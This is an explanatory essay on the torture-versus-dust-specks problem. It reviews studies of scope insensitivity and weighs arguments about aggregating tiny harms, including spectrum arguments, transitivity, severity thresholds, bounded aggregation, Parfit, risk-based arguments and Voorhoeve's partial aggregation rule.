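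The fall may also depend on names and faces. Dickert, Kleber and colleagues (2016), in *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect*, asked 168 people in Bonn how much they would hypothetically donate to one African child or to five. With names and photographs, the average was €64 for one child and €35 for five. With neither, it was €33 for one and €51 for five. The exact averages mean little, because each group had only about forty people and their answers varied widely. Across the whole study, the number of children had no detectable effect. The 3^^^3 people in the dust speck case have no names or faces, so the closer comparison is the anonymous children, for whom the average was higher with five than with one.

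In their last study, which was about deaths rather than donations, Västfjäll and colleagues asked 559 students in Oregon to imagine planning for a leak of toxic gas from a derailed train. The students chose between two plans, each with two equally likely outcomes. Under the first, either 40 or 60 people would die. Under the second, either 150 people would die or nobody would. About half the students chose the second plan. In another version, the better outcome of the second plan was the death of one engineer, whose name and picture the students saw. Only 34% chose the plan in this version, although its expected number of deaths rose only from 75 to 75.5. With two engineers the figure was 33%, and with three it was 40%.

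The researchers think one identified death weighed heavily and further deaths added little. But the first death also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many of the students who chose the riskier plan had given as their reason. An unnamed victim might have put people off just as much, but the researchers didn't test this, so they can't separate the effect of a name from the effect of losing that chance. The small recovery with three engineers wasn't statistically significant.

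### A sense of number that compresses

People may also respond weakly to large numbers because they perceive quantities by ratio. A second candle makes a room lit by one much brighter, but hardly anyone would notice one more candle added to a hundred. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of sensation, proposed that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, so that each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation. People's rough sense of number works similarly. At a glance, you can tell 10 dots from 20 about as easily as 100 from 200, but you'd struggle to tell 100 from 110.

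If people's sense of loss works like this, they will value saving a given number of lives less when many others are dying. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues reported this effect in 1997 and called it psychophysical numbing. In one comparison, people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 at risk to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. On a logarithmic scale, reducing deaths from 11,000 to 6,500 is an improvement of ln(11,000/6,500), or 0.53. Reducing them from 250,000 to 245,500 is an improvement of 0.018, so the first reduction would feel about 29 times as large.

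The finding hasn't held up well. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat two of the 1997 studies in *Numbing or sensitization* (2021). FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. Three attempts to replicate the first study failed and found the opposite effect, which the researchers call sensitization. People sometimes use "psychophysical numbing" to mean the broader idea that each extra life adds less value than the one before, and that idea doesn't depend on this experiment.

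*Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026) supports it better. In the study, 25 people in Britain imagined being a government minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of twelve projects to save people from floods, six in the UK and six abroad. They allocated an average of £13,175 to save one British life, £2,972 per person to save five, and about £7 per person to save more than 10,000. Total spending rose by roughly £14,000 for every tenfold increase in the number of people, which is close to what a logarithmic scale predicts.

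The £100,000 limit must have held back spending on the largest groups, but it can't explain the pattern for small ones. At £13,175 each, five lives would have cost about £66,000, well within the budget, but participants allocated about £15,000 in total. They also saw projects of every size, so they had more to compare than the shoppers in Atlanta did.

The same participants then lay in a brain scanner and read 200 short headlines about real groups at risk of death, ranging from one person to tens of thousands. Half the headlines were about the UK and half about 56 other countries. Two seconds after each headline appeared, participants learned whether the group had lived or died. Another hundred items were about the possible loss of credits in a prize draw.

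When more credits were at risk, activity increased in several areas of the brain. When more British lives were at risk, activity increased in no area and decreased in many. For lives abroad, the response in most of the relevant areas was low for one person, higher for groups of two to 500, and low again for larger groups. The researchers devised the test for this rise and fall after looking at the data, so the result is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, although earlier work had suggested such a curve. The sample was also small and mostly left-leaning.

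A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily mean less concern. In three areas that respond to other people's pain, the difference in response between reading that people had died and reading that they had survived grew with the number of people, so brain activity did reflect scale in one respect. And for British lives, participants spent more as the number at risk rose, even though their brain response to the headlines fell.

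A compressed sense of number can't be the whole explanation. It works on things people can see or hear, such as dots and candles, while the number in a questionnaire is usually a row of digits. Someone who reads "200,000 birds" can say, if asked, that this is ten times 20,000, but she may not make the comparison on her own.

### Seeing different numbers side by side

Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which people's preferences changed depending on whether they saw the options together or one at a time. Their explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some features carry little weight when an option is seen alone because people can't tell whether those features are good or bad. In an experiment by Hsee, people put a price on used music dictionaries. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw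 both offered far more for the one with 20,000 entries. When separate groups each saw only one, the group with the newer-looking dictionary offered more. A torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect without a comparison, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

Like someone who sees a single dictionary, each shopper in Atlanta read one number of birds, with no other number to show whether it was large. Boyle argues that this is harder than ordinary shopping, because in a shop people can see the alternatives. Since the 1990s, many economists have moved to choice experiments, in which each person sees several levels of damage at different prices and picks the option they prefer. Boyle cites work by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato, who found more sensitivity to scope in a choice experiment than in a matching contingent valuation survey.

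He also cites evidence that people in choice experiments may overstate what they would actually pay by even more than people in the older surveys do. Asking about 2,000 birds alongside 200,000 also strongly suggests to people that their answers should differ. Some will notice something they care about and had overlooked, while others will just try to look consistent. A larger difference between the two answers doesn't show which of these happened.

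Comparing two quantities directly doesn't make people's valuations proportional either. Li and colleagues asked each of 248 people in the United States how much they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. The averages were $51.80 and $58.53. People have good reasons to pay less than double for twice as many CDs, since they can only listen to one at a time. But the increase also varied with stress. People who reported little chronic stress would pay about $11 more for the extra five CDs, while those who reported a lot would pay only about $2 more, an increase that was not statistically significant. This correlation doesn't show that stress causes insensitivity to quantity, but it suggests that people vary in how much attention they can spare for a number, even when they see both numbers.

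In the dust speck case, the reader compares one torture with 3^^^3 specks. The case omits the comparison that would help her most, between 3^^^3 specks and a thousand specks, so she has nothing against which to judge the size of the crowd. If she made that comparison, she would almost certainly say that 3^^^3 specks are worse. It still wouldn't follow that 3^^^3 specks are worse than torture, because that depends on how their badness grows with their number.

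### Four curves

Suppose that *n* people each suffer the same small harm. You can describe how bad this feels in total with a curve, and four simple shapes cover most of what the experiments suggest:

- **Linear:** *v·n*. Every victim adds the same amount, *v*.
- **Logarithmic:** *v*·ln(1+*n*). Every victim adds something, but less than the one before, and the total has no upper limit.
- **Bounded:** *L*(1−e^(−*n/k*)). The total climbs towards a ceiling, *L*, and never passes it. The number *k* sets how quickly it gets there.
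- **Rising then falling:** for example *v·n*·e^(−*n/k*). The total reaches a peak when there are *k* victims and then drops back towards zero.

Suppose a great harm to one person counts as 10 and *v* is 0.01. With the ceiling *L* at 1 and *k* at 100, a single speck also counts as about 0.01 on the bounded curve.

| Victims | Linear | Logarithmic | Bounded | Rising then falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
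| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.07 | just under 1 | 0.0005 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.14 | just under 1 | almost 0 |
| 10^434 | 10^432 | about 10 | just under 1 | almost 0 |

The linear curve reaches 10 at 1,000 victims and exceeds it at 1,001. For the logarithmic curve to reach 10, ln(1+*n*) must equal 1,000, which requires *n* to be about e^1000, or roughly 10^434. That is far more than the number of atoms in the known universe, so no real population could be large enough. Someone whose feelings followed this curve would say that no number of specks could outweigh torture, and she would be right for any number she was likely to encounter.

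But she would be wrong about 3^^^3. Even a tower of four 3s is far larger than 10^434, and taking the natural logarithm of a tower of 3s only removes one layer and multiplies the rest by about 1.1, which hardly matters when there are trillions of layers. Even on a curve that grows so slowly that each extra layer of victims adds only 0.01, 3^^^3 specks would still count as about 76 billion.

So diminishing sensitivity isn't enough for the view that no number of specks could be as bad as torture. That view needs the curve to have a ceiling lower than the great harm. With *L* at 20 and *k* at 2,000, the bounded curve starts out as before but passes 10 at about 1,390 victims. The rising and falling curve also has a ceiling, at its peak, but it is a strange way to measure harm because each new victim beyond the peak makes the total smaller. With *k* at 10,000, about 1,100 specks would be worse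 than the torture, but 40,000 would not be. People's feelings might behave like that, but hardly anyone would defend it as a view about which outcome is worse.

The bounded curve is also awkward because it flattens so early. In the example, 1,000 victims already bring the total to within 0.00005 of its ceiling, so the rest of the 3^^^3 victims together add less than that. A larger *k* delays this but can't prevent it. A curve of this shape doesn't prove that people who refuse to add up tiny harms are making a mistake, though some writers treat it as proof. It only describes the answers it was fitted to, and people may have good reasons for those answers.

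The experiments don't all fit one curve. From 2,000 to 200,000 birds, a logarithmic curve rises by about 60%, but the average offer in Atlanta rose by 10%, which looks more like a curve close to its ceiling. The response to photographs of pandas looks similar, while the response to dots is steeper. Gifts to named children fall from the first added child, gifts to anonymous children seem to rise, and spending on flood victims follows the logarithm fairly well. If people valued victims according to a fixed curve, replacing a photograph with a dot shouldn't change it. More likely, they work out an answer when asked, using whatever the question makes easy to notice.

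These studies also could not have shown a ceiling on how bad people think a harm is, because they measured what people would spend, which is limited for other reasons. The flood study limited the budget, and people's incomes limit what they can offer to save birds. The dust speck case involves no spending, only a choice between two outcomes.

The studies involve between one and a few hundred thousand victims, who nearly always face death or hunger. None of the experiments involved a harm as slight as a speck of dust, let alone an astronomical number of them, and people may well treat deaths and specks differently. Someone who gives too little weight to the ten-thousandth death would probably agree, on reflection, that it matters as much as the first, but might not agree that the ten-thousandth speck matters at all next to a torture. To find out, researchers have to ask people to trade the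 severity of harms against their number, which some surveys have since done. Even then, answers about a few hundred thousand victims would not show whether people's concern keeps rising indefinitely or levels off at a million victims.

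## Arguments that enough tiny harms outweigh one great harm

Nobody can picture 3^^^3 people, and surveys about birds and hungry children don't show how bad 3^^^3 specks would be. People who think the specks are worse than the torture therefore start from smaller comparisons that nearly everyone would make the same way, and link or repeat them until an enormous number of tiny harms outweighs a great one.

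### The spectrum argument

The best-known argument of this kind is the spectrum argument, which moves from a great harm to a tiny one by small steps, each trading slightly less severity for many more victims. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed versions of it in the 1990s, and Yudkowsky used one in 2008 to defend choosing the torture. Bentham's Bulldog restated it in March 2026. Spelled out, it goes like this:

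1. Replacement: if you make a harm very slightly less severe but inflict it on a thousand times as many people, you make things worse.
2. Small steps: a finite series of these replacements leads from fifty years of torture to a dust speck.
3. Transitivity: if A is worse than B, which is itself worse than C, A must also be worse than C.
4. Conclusion: some finite number of dust specks is worse than fifty years of torture.

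Replacement is hard to reject at the start, because hardly anyone would condemn a thousand people to forty-nine and a half years of torture to spare one person fifty years of it.

To see how many people the argument needs, suppose the torture has a severity of 1, a speck has a severity of 10^−12 (a trillionth), and severity falls by 1% at each step. After *n* steps the severity is 0.99^*n*, which reaches 10^−12 when *n* is 12·ln 10 / −ln 0.99, or about 2,750.

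| Step | Severity of each person's harm | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 10^300 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 10^3,000 |
| 2,750 | 10^−12 | 10^8,250 |

The last number has 8,251 digits and would fill a few printed pages. A tower of just four 3s has about 3.6 trillion digits. Even if severity fell by only a millionth of 1% at each step, the final number would have only about 8.3 billion digits. If 10^8,250 specks are worse than the torture, and more specks are worse than fewer, then 3^^^3 specks are worse than the torture.

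The percentages only make the example easier to follow. Several readers of the 2026 post objected that suffering doesn't behave like arithmetic. In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* (2026), a follow-up two days later, Bentham's Bulldog answered that the argument doesn't require measuring pain. It can use any quantity that varies with pain, such as water temperature. He imagines one person in scalding water at 200 degrees, then 100 people at 199.99 degrees, 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees, and so on. If these are degrees Fahrenheit, 9,000 steps lead to 10^18,000 people in an uncomfortably hot bath at 110 degrees. One reader pointed out that slightly cooler water may not hurt any less. If so, the larger group is clearly worse off, and the step still holds.

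The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the torture is worse has to reject a premise. Bentham's Bulldog thinks you should give up the judgement about torture instead, because a principle covers many cases and a judgement covers only one. If our moral intuitions are right 90% of the time, a true principle that covers 100 cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is weak evidence against it. This assumes that our mistakes are independent. We accept Replacement because it looks right at each step we try, and the steps are so alike that if we were wrong about one, we would probably be wrong about many.

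### Denying that "worse than" is transitive

Rachels and Temkin instead concluded from the same kind of steps that "worse than" is not transitive. They found each replacement convincing, but they were also convinced that no amount of mild discomfort is as bad as torture. Temkin argues that what matters about an outcome can depend on what you compare it with. On his view, the number of victims decides which outcome is worse when two harms are almost equally severe, but severity decides when one harm is torture and the other is an irritation. He doubts that badness is like height, which stays the same whoever a person stands next to.

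Bentham's Bulldog repeats a standard objection, the money pump. It applies to someone who accepts every step in the table but also thinks the torture is worse than the specks. She starts with the 10^8,250 specks and pays a penny to move up one step, to an outcome she considers better. After 2,750 such trades she has arrived at the torture, and she pays one more penny to swap it for the specks, which leaves her where she started but $27.51 poorer.

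She could refuse to start because she can see that the trades lead in a circle. That seems to be an ordinary reason to refuse, even though Bentham's Bulldog thinks the value of a trade shouldn't depend on which trades come before or after it. She has a harder problem if someone offers her all 2,751 outcomes at once, because whichever one she picks, she thinks another is better.

He also argues that denying transitivity leads to contradictions when outcomes come in pairs. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. One universe contains A and B, far apart, and another contains B and C. The first seems better, since A is better than B and B is better than C. But if you match B with B and A with C, the second seems better, since the Bs are equal and C is better than A. Temkin could say that you can't judge a universe by matching up its parts, but then he would have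 to give up another very plausible principle.

Denying transitivity may not remove the strangeness of preferring the specks. Bentham's Bulldog cites an argument by the philosopher Theron Pummer, which you can apply by comparing each step in the table directly with the torture. At step 1, the harm would be worse than one torture if enough people suffered it. At step 2,750, supposedly no number of people would be enough. So between them there must be two neighbouring steps where enough people suffering the slightly greater harm would outweigh the torture, but no number suffering the slightly smaller harm would. This boundary follows whether or not "worse than" is transitive.

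### A threshold in severity

Many people who prefer the specks hold that no number of harms below a certain severity can outweigh one above it. One reader suggested that the threshold falls where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would do anything to make it stop. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carried the 2026 post, divided pain into five levels, from sensations people ignore to agony in which they can't think at all.

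Avi Parrack, a colleague of Bentham's Bulldog, pointed out that nature is full of sudden transitions. If you start with a little water in a thimble, and repeatedly warm it imperceptibly and multiply the number of molecules by 100,000, each step seems to give you more water, but eventually it all evaporates.

Pain may well jump like this at some temperature, but to stop the spectrum argument, a defender of the specks needs a jump that no number of people can make up for. If pain just above the threshold is a million times as bad as pain just below it, you can multiply the number of victims by a billion at that step and continue to lower temperatures.

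This has implications that are hard to accept wherever the threshold falls. If it falls between steps 1,000 and 1,001, one person's pain is worse than the pain of 3^^^3 people who each suffer 99% as much. Another participant in the forum discussion imagined that holding a hand in 53°C water crosses the threshold after exactly one minute. You can either spare all eight billion people on Earth 59.9 seconds of this or remove a 10^−100 chance that one person suffers it for 60.1 seconds. If no amount of pain below the threshold can outweigh pain above it, or even a risk of pain above it, you should help the one person.

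The commenter who described the five levels replied that if people can't feel the difference between two pains, both belong on the same side of the line. But if a series of pains runs from the worst to the mildest, and nobody can feel the difference between one pain and the next, this rule puts them all on the same side, so there is no line.

Someone could say that the line is vague, like the line between childhood and adulthood. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad, but this is more an assertion than an argument. Still, vagueness helps less here than usual. We can live with a vague line between childhood and adulthood because a day either way rarely matters much, but here the suffering of any number of people depends on where the line falls.

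In *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks*, Bentham's Bulldog supposes that the colour of the light in a room affects when pain becomes unbearable. If no amount of bearable pain can outweigh unbearable pain, a change of lighting that pushed people past that threshold could be worse than torturing a googolplex times as many people just below it.

He also uses duration to get around a threshold in intensity. The chain starts with one person suffering ten minutes of pain just above the threshold. Each step shortens the pain by one second and multiplies the number of victims by 100,000, so after 599 steps, 10^2,995 people each suffer for one second. The chain then crosses the threshold by replacing each second of pain with ten minutes of pain just below it, which surely makes things worse. To reject this argument, you would have to say that shortening an agony by a second can make it less bad overall,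 however many more people suffer it.

One can reject Replacement without drawing a sharp line. Ibrahim Dagher, who commented on the 2026 post, defends bounded aggregation, the view that each further harm of a given severity adds less than the one before and the total never passes a ceiling, as with the bounded curve for feelings.

Suppose the total follows the bounded curve with *k* at 100, so that any number of equal harms can count for at most 100 times as much as one of them. One torture counts as about 1. A thousand tortures that are 1% milder count as nearly 99, so the first step makes things worse. But a million tortures that are milder by another 1% can't count for more than 98.01, so the second step makes things slightly better. Replacement fails at the second step because there are already a thousand victims. It would hold if there were only one. Any number of dust specks can count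 for at most 10^−10, far less than one torture.

Bounded aggregation makes the badness of one person's pain depend on how many strangers are also in pain, even in galaxies that can never affect each other. Bentham's Bulldog finds this very hard to believe. In the example above, after about 2,800 tortures, the next torture counts for less than the first dust speck. Dagher could set the ceiling much higher. If equal harms can together count for up to 100 billion times as much as one of them, the specks still can't outweigh a torture, and a further torture counts for less than the first speck only after nearly three trillion tortures, more than twenty times the number of people who have ever lived. But it is hard to see why a further torture should matter so little after any number of others.

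### Whether separate people's pains form a sum

The forum commenter with the five levels also objected to adding up the harms at all. The commenter argued that a trillion specks in a trillion eyes are a trillion isolated events, and that no "Super-Observer" feels them all together. The commenter asked in what sense a catastrophe has happened if nobody in the universe experiences one. This objection belongs to a long tradition that includes John Rawls, who complained in 1971 that utilitarianism doesn't take seriously the distinction between persons, because it treats gains and losses to different people as if they all fell within one life.

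Nobody feels the total of many tiny harms, but the same is true of a thousand tortures, which are still worse than one. If badness depended only on the worst thing any single person went through, a thousand people suffering forty-nine and a half years of torture would be better than one person suffering fifty. Another participant asked whether the painless death of everything on Earth would be a catastrophe, given that nobody would experience it. The commenter accepted that it wouldn't be, since nobody would be left to miss anything. That answer is consistent with the commenter's view, but most people would take it as a reason to reject the view.

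The commenter's preference for the specks doesn't seem to depend on separateness. In a test case involving reincarnation, the commenter wouldn't hesitate to choose infinitely many lives, each with a minute of irritation from a speck, over a single one-minute life of agony. All of these specks happen to the same person, so separateness can't explain the choice. Rachels and Temkin also discuss trades between agony and mild discomfort within one very long life, and the spectrum argument works just as well there. Someone who prefers the specks in both cases probably thinks that agony is different in kind from irritation, which raises the problem of where the threshold falls again.

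### Parfit on taking turns

In "Justifiability to Each Person", Derek Parfit argues against ignoring small benefits, and his argument doesn't add up benefits across people. He considers the view that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. Following this view can leave everyone worse off, even though hardly anybody would notice a minute. Suppose a community has 1,000,001 members, and everyone takes a turn at being the one person who gets the year. Each member then gains a year but misses out on a million minutes, which is nearly two years.

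Each member gains a year of life, or 525,600 minutes, once. But she misses out on a minute on each of the other million members' turns, which adds up to about 1.9 years. She therefore dies 474,400 minutes, or about eleven months, earlier than if the community had always chosen the minutes, and so does everyone else. Parfit makes the same argument about a choice between saving one person from a year of pain and saving a million others from a minute each. If the community always helps the one person, everyone suffers more pain.

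If each of Parfit's million choices matters in the same way, it is hard to see how the first can be right when all of them together leave everybody worse off. Someone might object that choices can be wrong together even though each would be fine by itself. For example, one painkiller is harmless, but fifty in fifty minutes could kill you because each adds to the effect of those already in your body. Parfit's choices don't affect one another like this. Giving Ann a year means everyone else loses a minute, whether or not Bob gets a year tomorrow.

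The case differs from the dust speck case in that everyone who loses minutes also gets a year. You can show each member that she would have done better under the other policy, but you can't show this to the person facing fifty years of torture, because the choice happens once and she gains nothing from it.

Specks are also less straightforward than minutes. A million lost minutes add up to 1.9 years of life however you lose them. If 3^^^3 people took turns at escaping torture, each would receive nearly 3^^^3 specks, far more than could fit in a human lifetime. Even if lives were long enough to fit them in one at a time, with a rest after each, someone who would rather live through all those specks than be tortured once wouldn't agree that the policy had made everyone worse off. So Parfit's argument works against ignoring small losses of life or short spells of the same pain, but it doesn't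 show that specks can outweigh torture for someone who denies this even within a single life.

It does help with an objection that another reader made to the 2026 post. The reader said that nearly anyone would accept a speck in the eye to save a stranger from torture, so it makes no sense to choose torture on their behalf. Bentham's Bulldog replied that people with full information would prefer the torture because the specks really are worse, but this assumes what he is trying to prove.

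Parfit's case is a better answer. Every member of his community might gladly give up a minute so that a stranger could have another year, but if they all did so every time, they would all die eleven months sooner. Likewise, each volunteer compares only her own speck with the torture. Everyone already agrees that one speck is the lesser harm, so her choice is weak evidence about 3^^^3 specks together.

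### From small risks to great harms

People run small risks of terrible harm all the time, often for trivial benefits. In 1998 the philosopher Alastair Norcross used this to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* (Dougherty 2013) sets out Norcross's reasoning. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, because those risks would kill five people on average, and there is less than a 1% chance that nobody would die. But it is better for five million people to each run this risk than to each have a moderate headache for a day, since nobody thinks it is wrong to drive to the pharmacy for a painkiller. If "worse than" is transitive, five million headaches are worse than one death.

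Many philosophers who oppose aggregation would not accept this, because they don't think you can settle what to do by ranking outcomes from better to worse. Dougherty therefore considers only what you may do, and argues that two judgements most people share are inconsistent with each other. The first is that if you can either save Jones's life on one island or cure a billion headaches on another, you must save Jones. The second is that you may expose someone to a minuscule risk of death for her own small benefit, for example by driving her to the airport to spare her the subway.

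Imagine someone has swallowed a poison that will give her a headache and then kill her. You can bring her an antidote that will certainly save her life but leave the headache. Or you can bring one that prevents both the headache and her death, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If tiny risks are acceptable, you may bring the second antidote.

The next day, someone else is in the same position, and another the day after. Each risk is independent of the others, so if you may take it for one person, you may take it for each of them. After a billion people, you should expect one death on average, though the chance of at least one is only about 63%. After twenty billion, the chance that nobody has died is about two in a billion. With enough people, you can be as close to certain as you like that about one in every billion has died and the rest have lost their headaches.

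Dougherty adds the premise that if it is wrong to bring about some pattern of benefits and harms, it is also wrong to make that pattern nearly certain. Since you were allowed to bring the risky antidote each time, you must be allowed to cure 999,999,999 headaches rather than save one life. But most people say you may not do this when the life is Jones's. Dougherty doesn't say which judgement we should give up.

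You could object to the step in the argument that repeats the small risk many times. Parfit wrote in 1984 that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we will take it a very large number of times. Dougherty thinks this is a mistake. If you leave home and wonder whether you left the gas on, whether to go back depends on the risk and inconvenience that day, not on what you did last week. So if avoiding a lifetime of trips back isn't worth the total risk, avoiding one trip isn't worth its share of that risk.

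A more promising reply appeals to what each person could expect. The risky antidote is a good bet for everyone who takes it, including the one who turns out to be unlucky, so you could justify your choice to each of them beforehand. But you couldn't justify to Jones going to the other island to cure headaches, because Jones will certainly die if you do.

Dougherty answers with a case in which a giant roulette wheel distributes antidotes to a billion poisoned people. You can make either a billion vials that save lives but don't cure headaches, or 999,999,999 vials that do both, leaving one person, picked by the wheel, with nothing. Each person would again face a one-in-a-billion risk of death to be rid of a headache. But this time you know that exactly one of them will die, and Dougherty thinks it would clearly be wrong to choose the smaller batch.

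If each of the billion people would choose the risk for herself, it is hard to say on whose behalf you would be refusing it. Dougherty concedes that some people, especially in health and environmental policy, come to see such cases differently on reflection, and that his argument won't work on readers who don't share his intuition. But someone who accepts the smaller batch has already agreed that it can be right to let one person die to spare many people a headache, provided nobody knows beforehand who will die.

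Even if this reply works, it doesn't obviously justify choosing the torture, because Yudkowsky's victim never accepted a risk. Commenting on the 2026 post, the philosopher Elliott Thornley suggested imagining the choice before you know who you will be. You would then choose between a certain speck and a one-in-3^^^3 risk of torture. He thinks that if the risk is small enough, everyone would be better off taking it. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar argument to defend utilitarianism in the 1950s.

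Not everyone would take the risk. Dagher said he would rather have a guaranteed speck, even a slightly worse one, than a practically nonexistent chance of torture. The forum commenter said the same about a one-in-a-trillion chance. Another participant replied that people already live with much larger risks. In high-income countries, about 8.6 people in every 100,000 died in road accidents in 2023. If even one in a thousand of those deaths involves more than a minute of excruciating pain, the average person's yearly risk of such pain is at least 86,000 in a trillion.

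If any risk of agony matters more than any amount of mild discomfort, living normally becomes hard. Bentham's Bulldog points out that, on this view, you shouldn't scratch an itchy nose if doing so raises your chance of torture by one in a googolplex. One reader replied that tiny risks of agony come with equally tiny chances of great joy, which might cancel them out. That might answer the objection in everyday life, where you have no idea whether scratching your nose makes torture more or less likely. It doesn't help when you know that an action slightly raises the risk and has no compensating chance of joy.

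The philosopher Michael Huemer's version of the argument, as Bentham's Bulldog retells it, relies on combining many separate choices rather than on what anyone would choose for herself. Suppose you can either prevent everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or remove a one-in-*N* chance that one person is tortured, where *N* is unimaginably large. Preventing the stubbed toes seems better. Now imagine *N* galaxies, each with the same choice and unable to affect the others. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it seems better to do so in all of them. But then you have accepted one torture, on average, to prevent an enormous number of stubbed toes.

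The follow-up post describes one torture as practically guaranteed, but with *N* galaxies the chance of at least one is only about 63%. Using ten times as many galaxies fixes this by raising the chance to over 99.99%. The argument still requires you to judge each galaxy without regard to the others, and someone who accepts bounded aggregation already denies that you can. She can prevent the stubbed toes on Earth and refuse to do the same in every galaxy, but then she has to count the stubbed toes in distant galaxies before deciding what to do on Earth.

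Dagher accepts that drawback and still thinks no number of specks can outweigh a torture. But he assigns a probability of about 0.4 to the view that harms simply add up, and says the argument from risk worries him most.

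## Rules that add up harms only when they are of similar size

Many moral philosophers prefer a different way from Dagher's ceiling to stop tiny harms from outweighing a great one. Their approach, partial aggregation, adds up only harms close enough in size to the greater one. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff illustrate the two judgements behind it. If you can save either one person from death or a thousand people from paraplegia, it seems clear that you should help the thousand. If you can save either one person from death or any number of people from a short, mild migraine, many people find it just as clear that you should save the life.

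Full aggregation fits only the first judgement, while the opposite view, that you should always help whoever has most to lose, fits only the second. The second judgement has also had some political force. In 1990 a state commission in Oregon proposed to rank treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor, by how much health they bought for the money. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve recounts in *Balancing small against large burdens* (2018) that capping teeth ranked above treating appendicitis that would otherwise be fatal, and that public outrage helped to defeat the ranking. The commission is often faulted for giving too little extra weight to people who were badly off, but any finite extra weight would only have raised the number of capped teeth needed to outweigh a life.

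Frances Kamm argued in 1993 that some gains and losses are too small to count in a decision when other people have much more at stake. T. M. Scanlon wrote in 1998 that the number of people who would suffer a lesser harm matters only if that harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one. Both were writing about whom you ought to help, as Tomlin points out in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017). Temkin applies a similar idea to which outcome is worse, and this commits him to denying that "worse than" is transitive.

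### Aggregate Relevant Claims

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), Voorhoeve turned the idea into an explicit rule, Aggregate Relevant Claims. It has five clauses:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to your help.
2. Claims compete if you can't satisfy them together.
3. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from your help, and the worse off she would be without it.
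4. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. You should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, each weighted by its strength.

We can use made-up numbers to see how the clauses work together. Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 1,000, a claim against paraplegia 500 and a claim against a migraine 1. Suppose also that a claim is relevant if it is at least a twentieth as strong as its strongest competitor. Each claim against paraplegia is half as strong as the claim to be saved from death, so all thousand are relevant, and together they win by 500,000 to 1,000. A claim against a migraine is only a thousandth as strong, so even a billion migraines add nothing to the total, and the claim to be saved from death wins. If clause 4 were removed, 1,001 migraines would outweigh the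 death.

A speck of dust is surely further in severity from fifty years of torture than a migraine is from death. The rule therefore implies that 3^^^3 specks have no weight against the torture, and that you should spare the one person.

The rule sets no upper limit on how much harms of similar size can add up to. The millionth person facing paraplegia counts as much as the first, so a further torture does not matter less because many strangers are already being tortured. Every migraine also counts if nobody on the other side of the choice faces anything much worse.

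The cut-off also depends on the size of the greater harm, so no single point on the scale of pain separates harms that matter from harms that don't. But any particular great harm still has a sharp cut-off. With these numbers, 21 people with claims of 50 outweigh a death, while no number of people with claims of 49.9 would.

### What people may put first

Voorhoeve proposes basing the line on how far people may favour themselves, rather than drawing it at a twentieth, which would be arbitrary. On this proposal, a claim is relevant if its holder could permissibly put it ahead of the strongest competing claim, comparing just the two. Under common-sense morality, you may care more about yourself than about a stranger, but only up to a point. Suppose you have a benign brain tumour that gives you constant, often severe headaches. You may spend your money on curing it even if the same money would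 have saved a stranger's life, so the tumour is relevant to a death. A small cyst on your hand that hurts about once a month isn't relevant to a death, because it would be indecently selfish to spend the money on curing it instead of saving the stranger.

Voorhoeve connects this with Adam Smith's account of sympathy, in which you imagine being in another person's position and having the feelings that would be proper there. You can do this for one person, or for several in turn, but not for a crowd. If a million people have cysts and one person is dying, you find that saving the life should come first, whoever's place you take. If the million have brain tumours, the people whose places you take legitimately disagree about what should come first. He thinks you then need some other way to decide, and he adds up the claims only at this stage.

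This gives people a reason, unrelated to misjudging large numbers, to refuse to count the specks, but the reason is still open to doubt. Someone with a cyst may agree that she should give way if only she and the dying person are involved, yet ask why that comparison should decide the case when a million others are in her position. Parfit's community raises the same doubt, because everyone in it ended up worse off after giving way one at a time. Voorhoeve could reply that its members took turns getting the benefit, whereas a person left to die of appendicitis gets nothing in return. That seems a fair reply for a single choice, but less so for a health service that makes such choices every day for the same population.

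Voorhoeve admits that it is also unclear exactly how far you may favour yourself, though this hardly matters for specks. Other defenders don't try to justify the cut-off. Victor Tadros, for example, treats it as a basic moral fact that a much stronger claim can cancel a weaker one.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Suppose now that a claim to be cured of a moderate ailment has a strength of 100 and a claim to be cured of a minor one has a strength of 10. With a death at 1,000 and the cut-off still at a twentieth, moderate ailments are relevant to death and minor ailments are relevant to moderate ones, but minor ailments are not relevant to death. Voorhoeve's rule then gives these answers when only two options are available:

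| Options | Totals of relevant claims | What you should do |
|---|---|---|
| Save one life, or cure 1,000 moderate ailments | 1,000 against 100,000 | Cure the moderate ailments |
| Cure 1,000 moderate ailments, or 1,000,000 minor ones | 100,000 against 10,000,000 | Cure the minor ailments |
| Save one life, or cure 1,000,000 minor ailments | 1,000 against 0 | Save the life |

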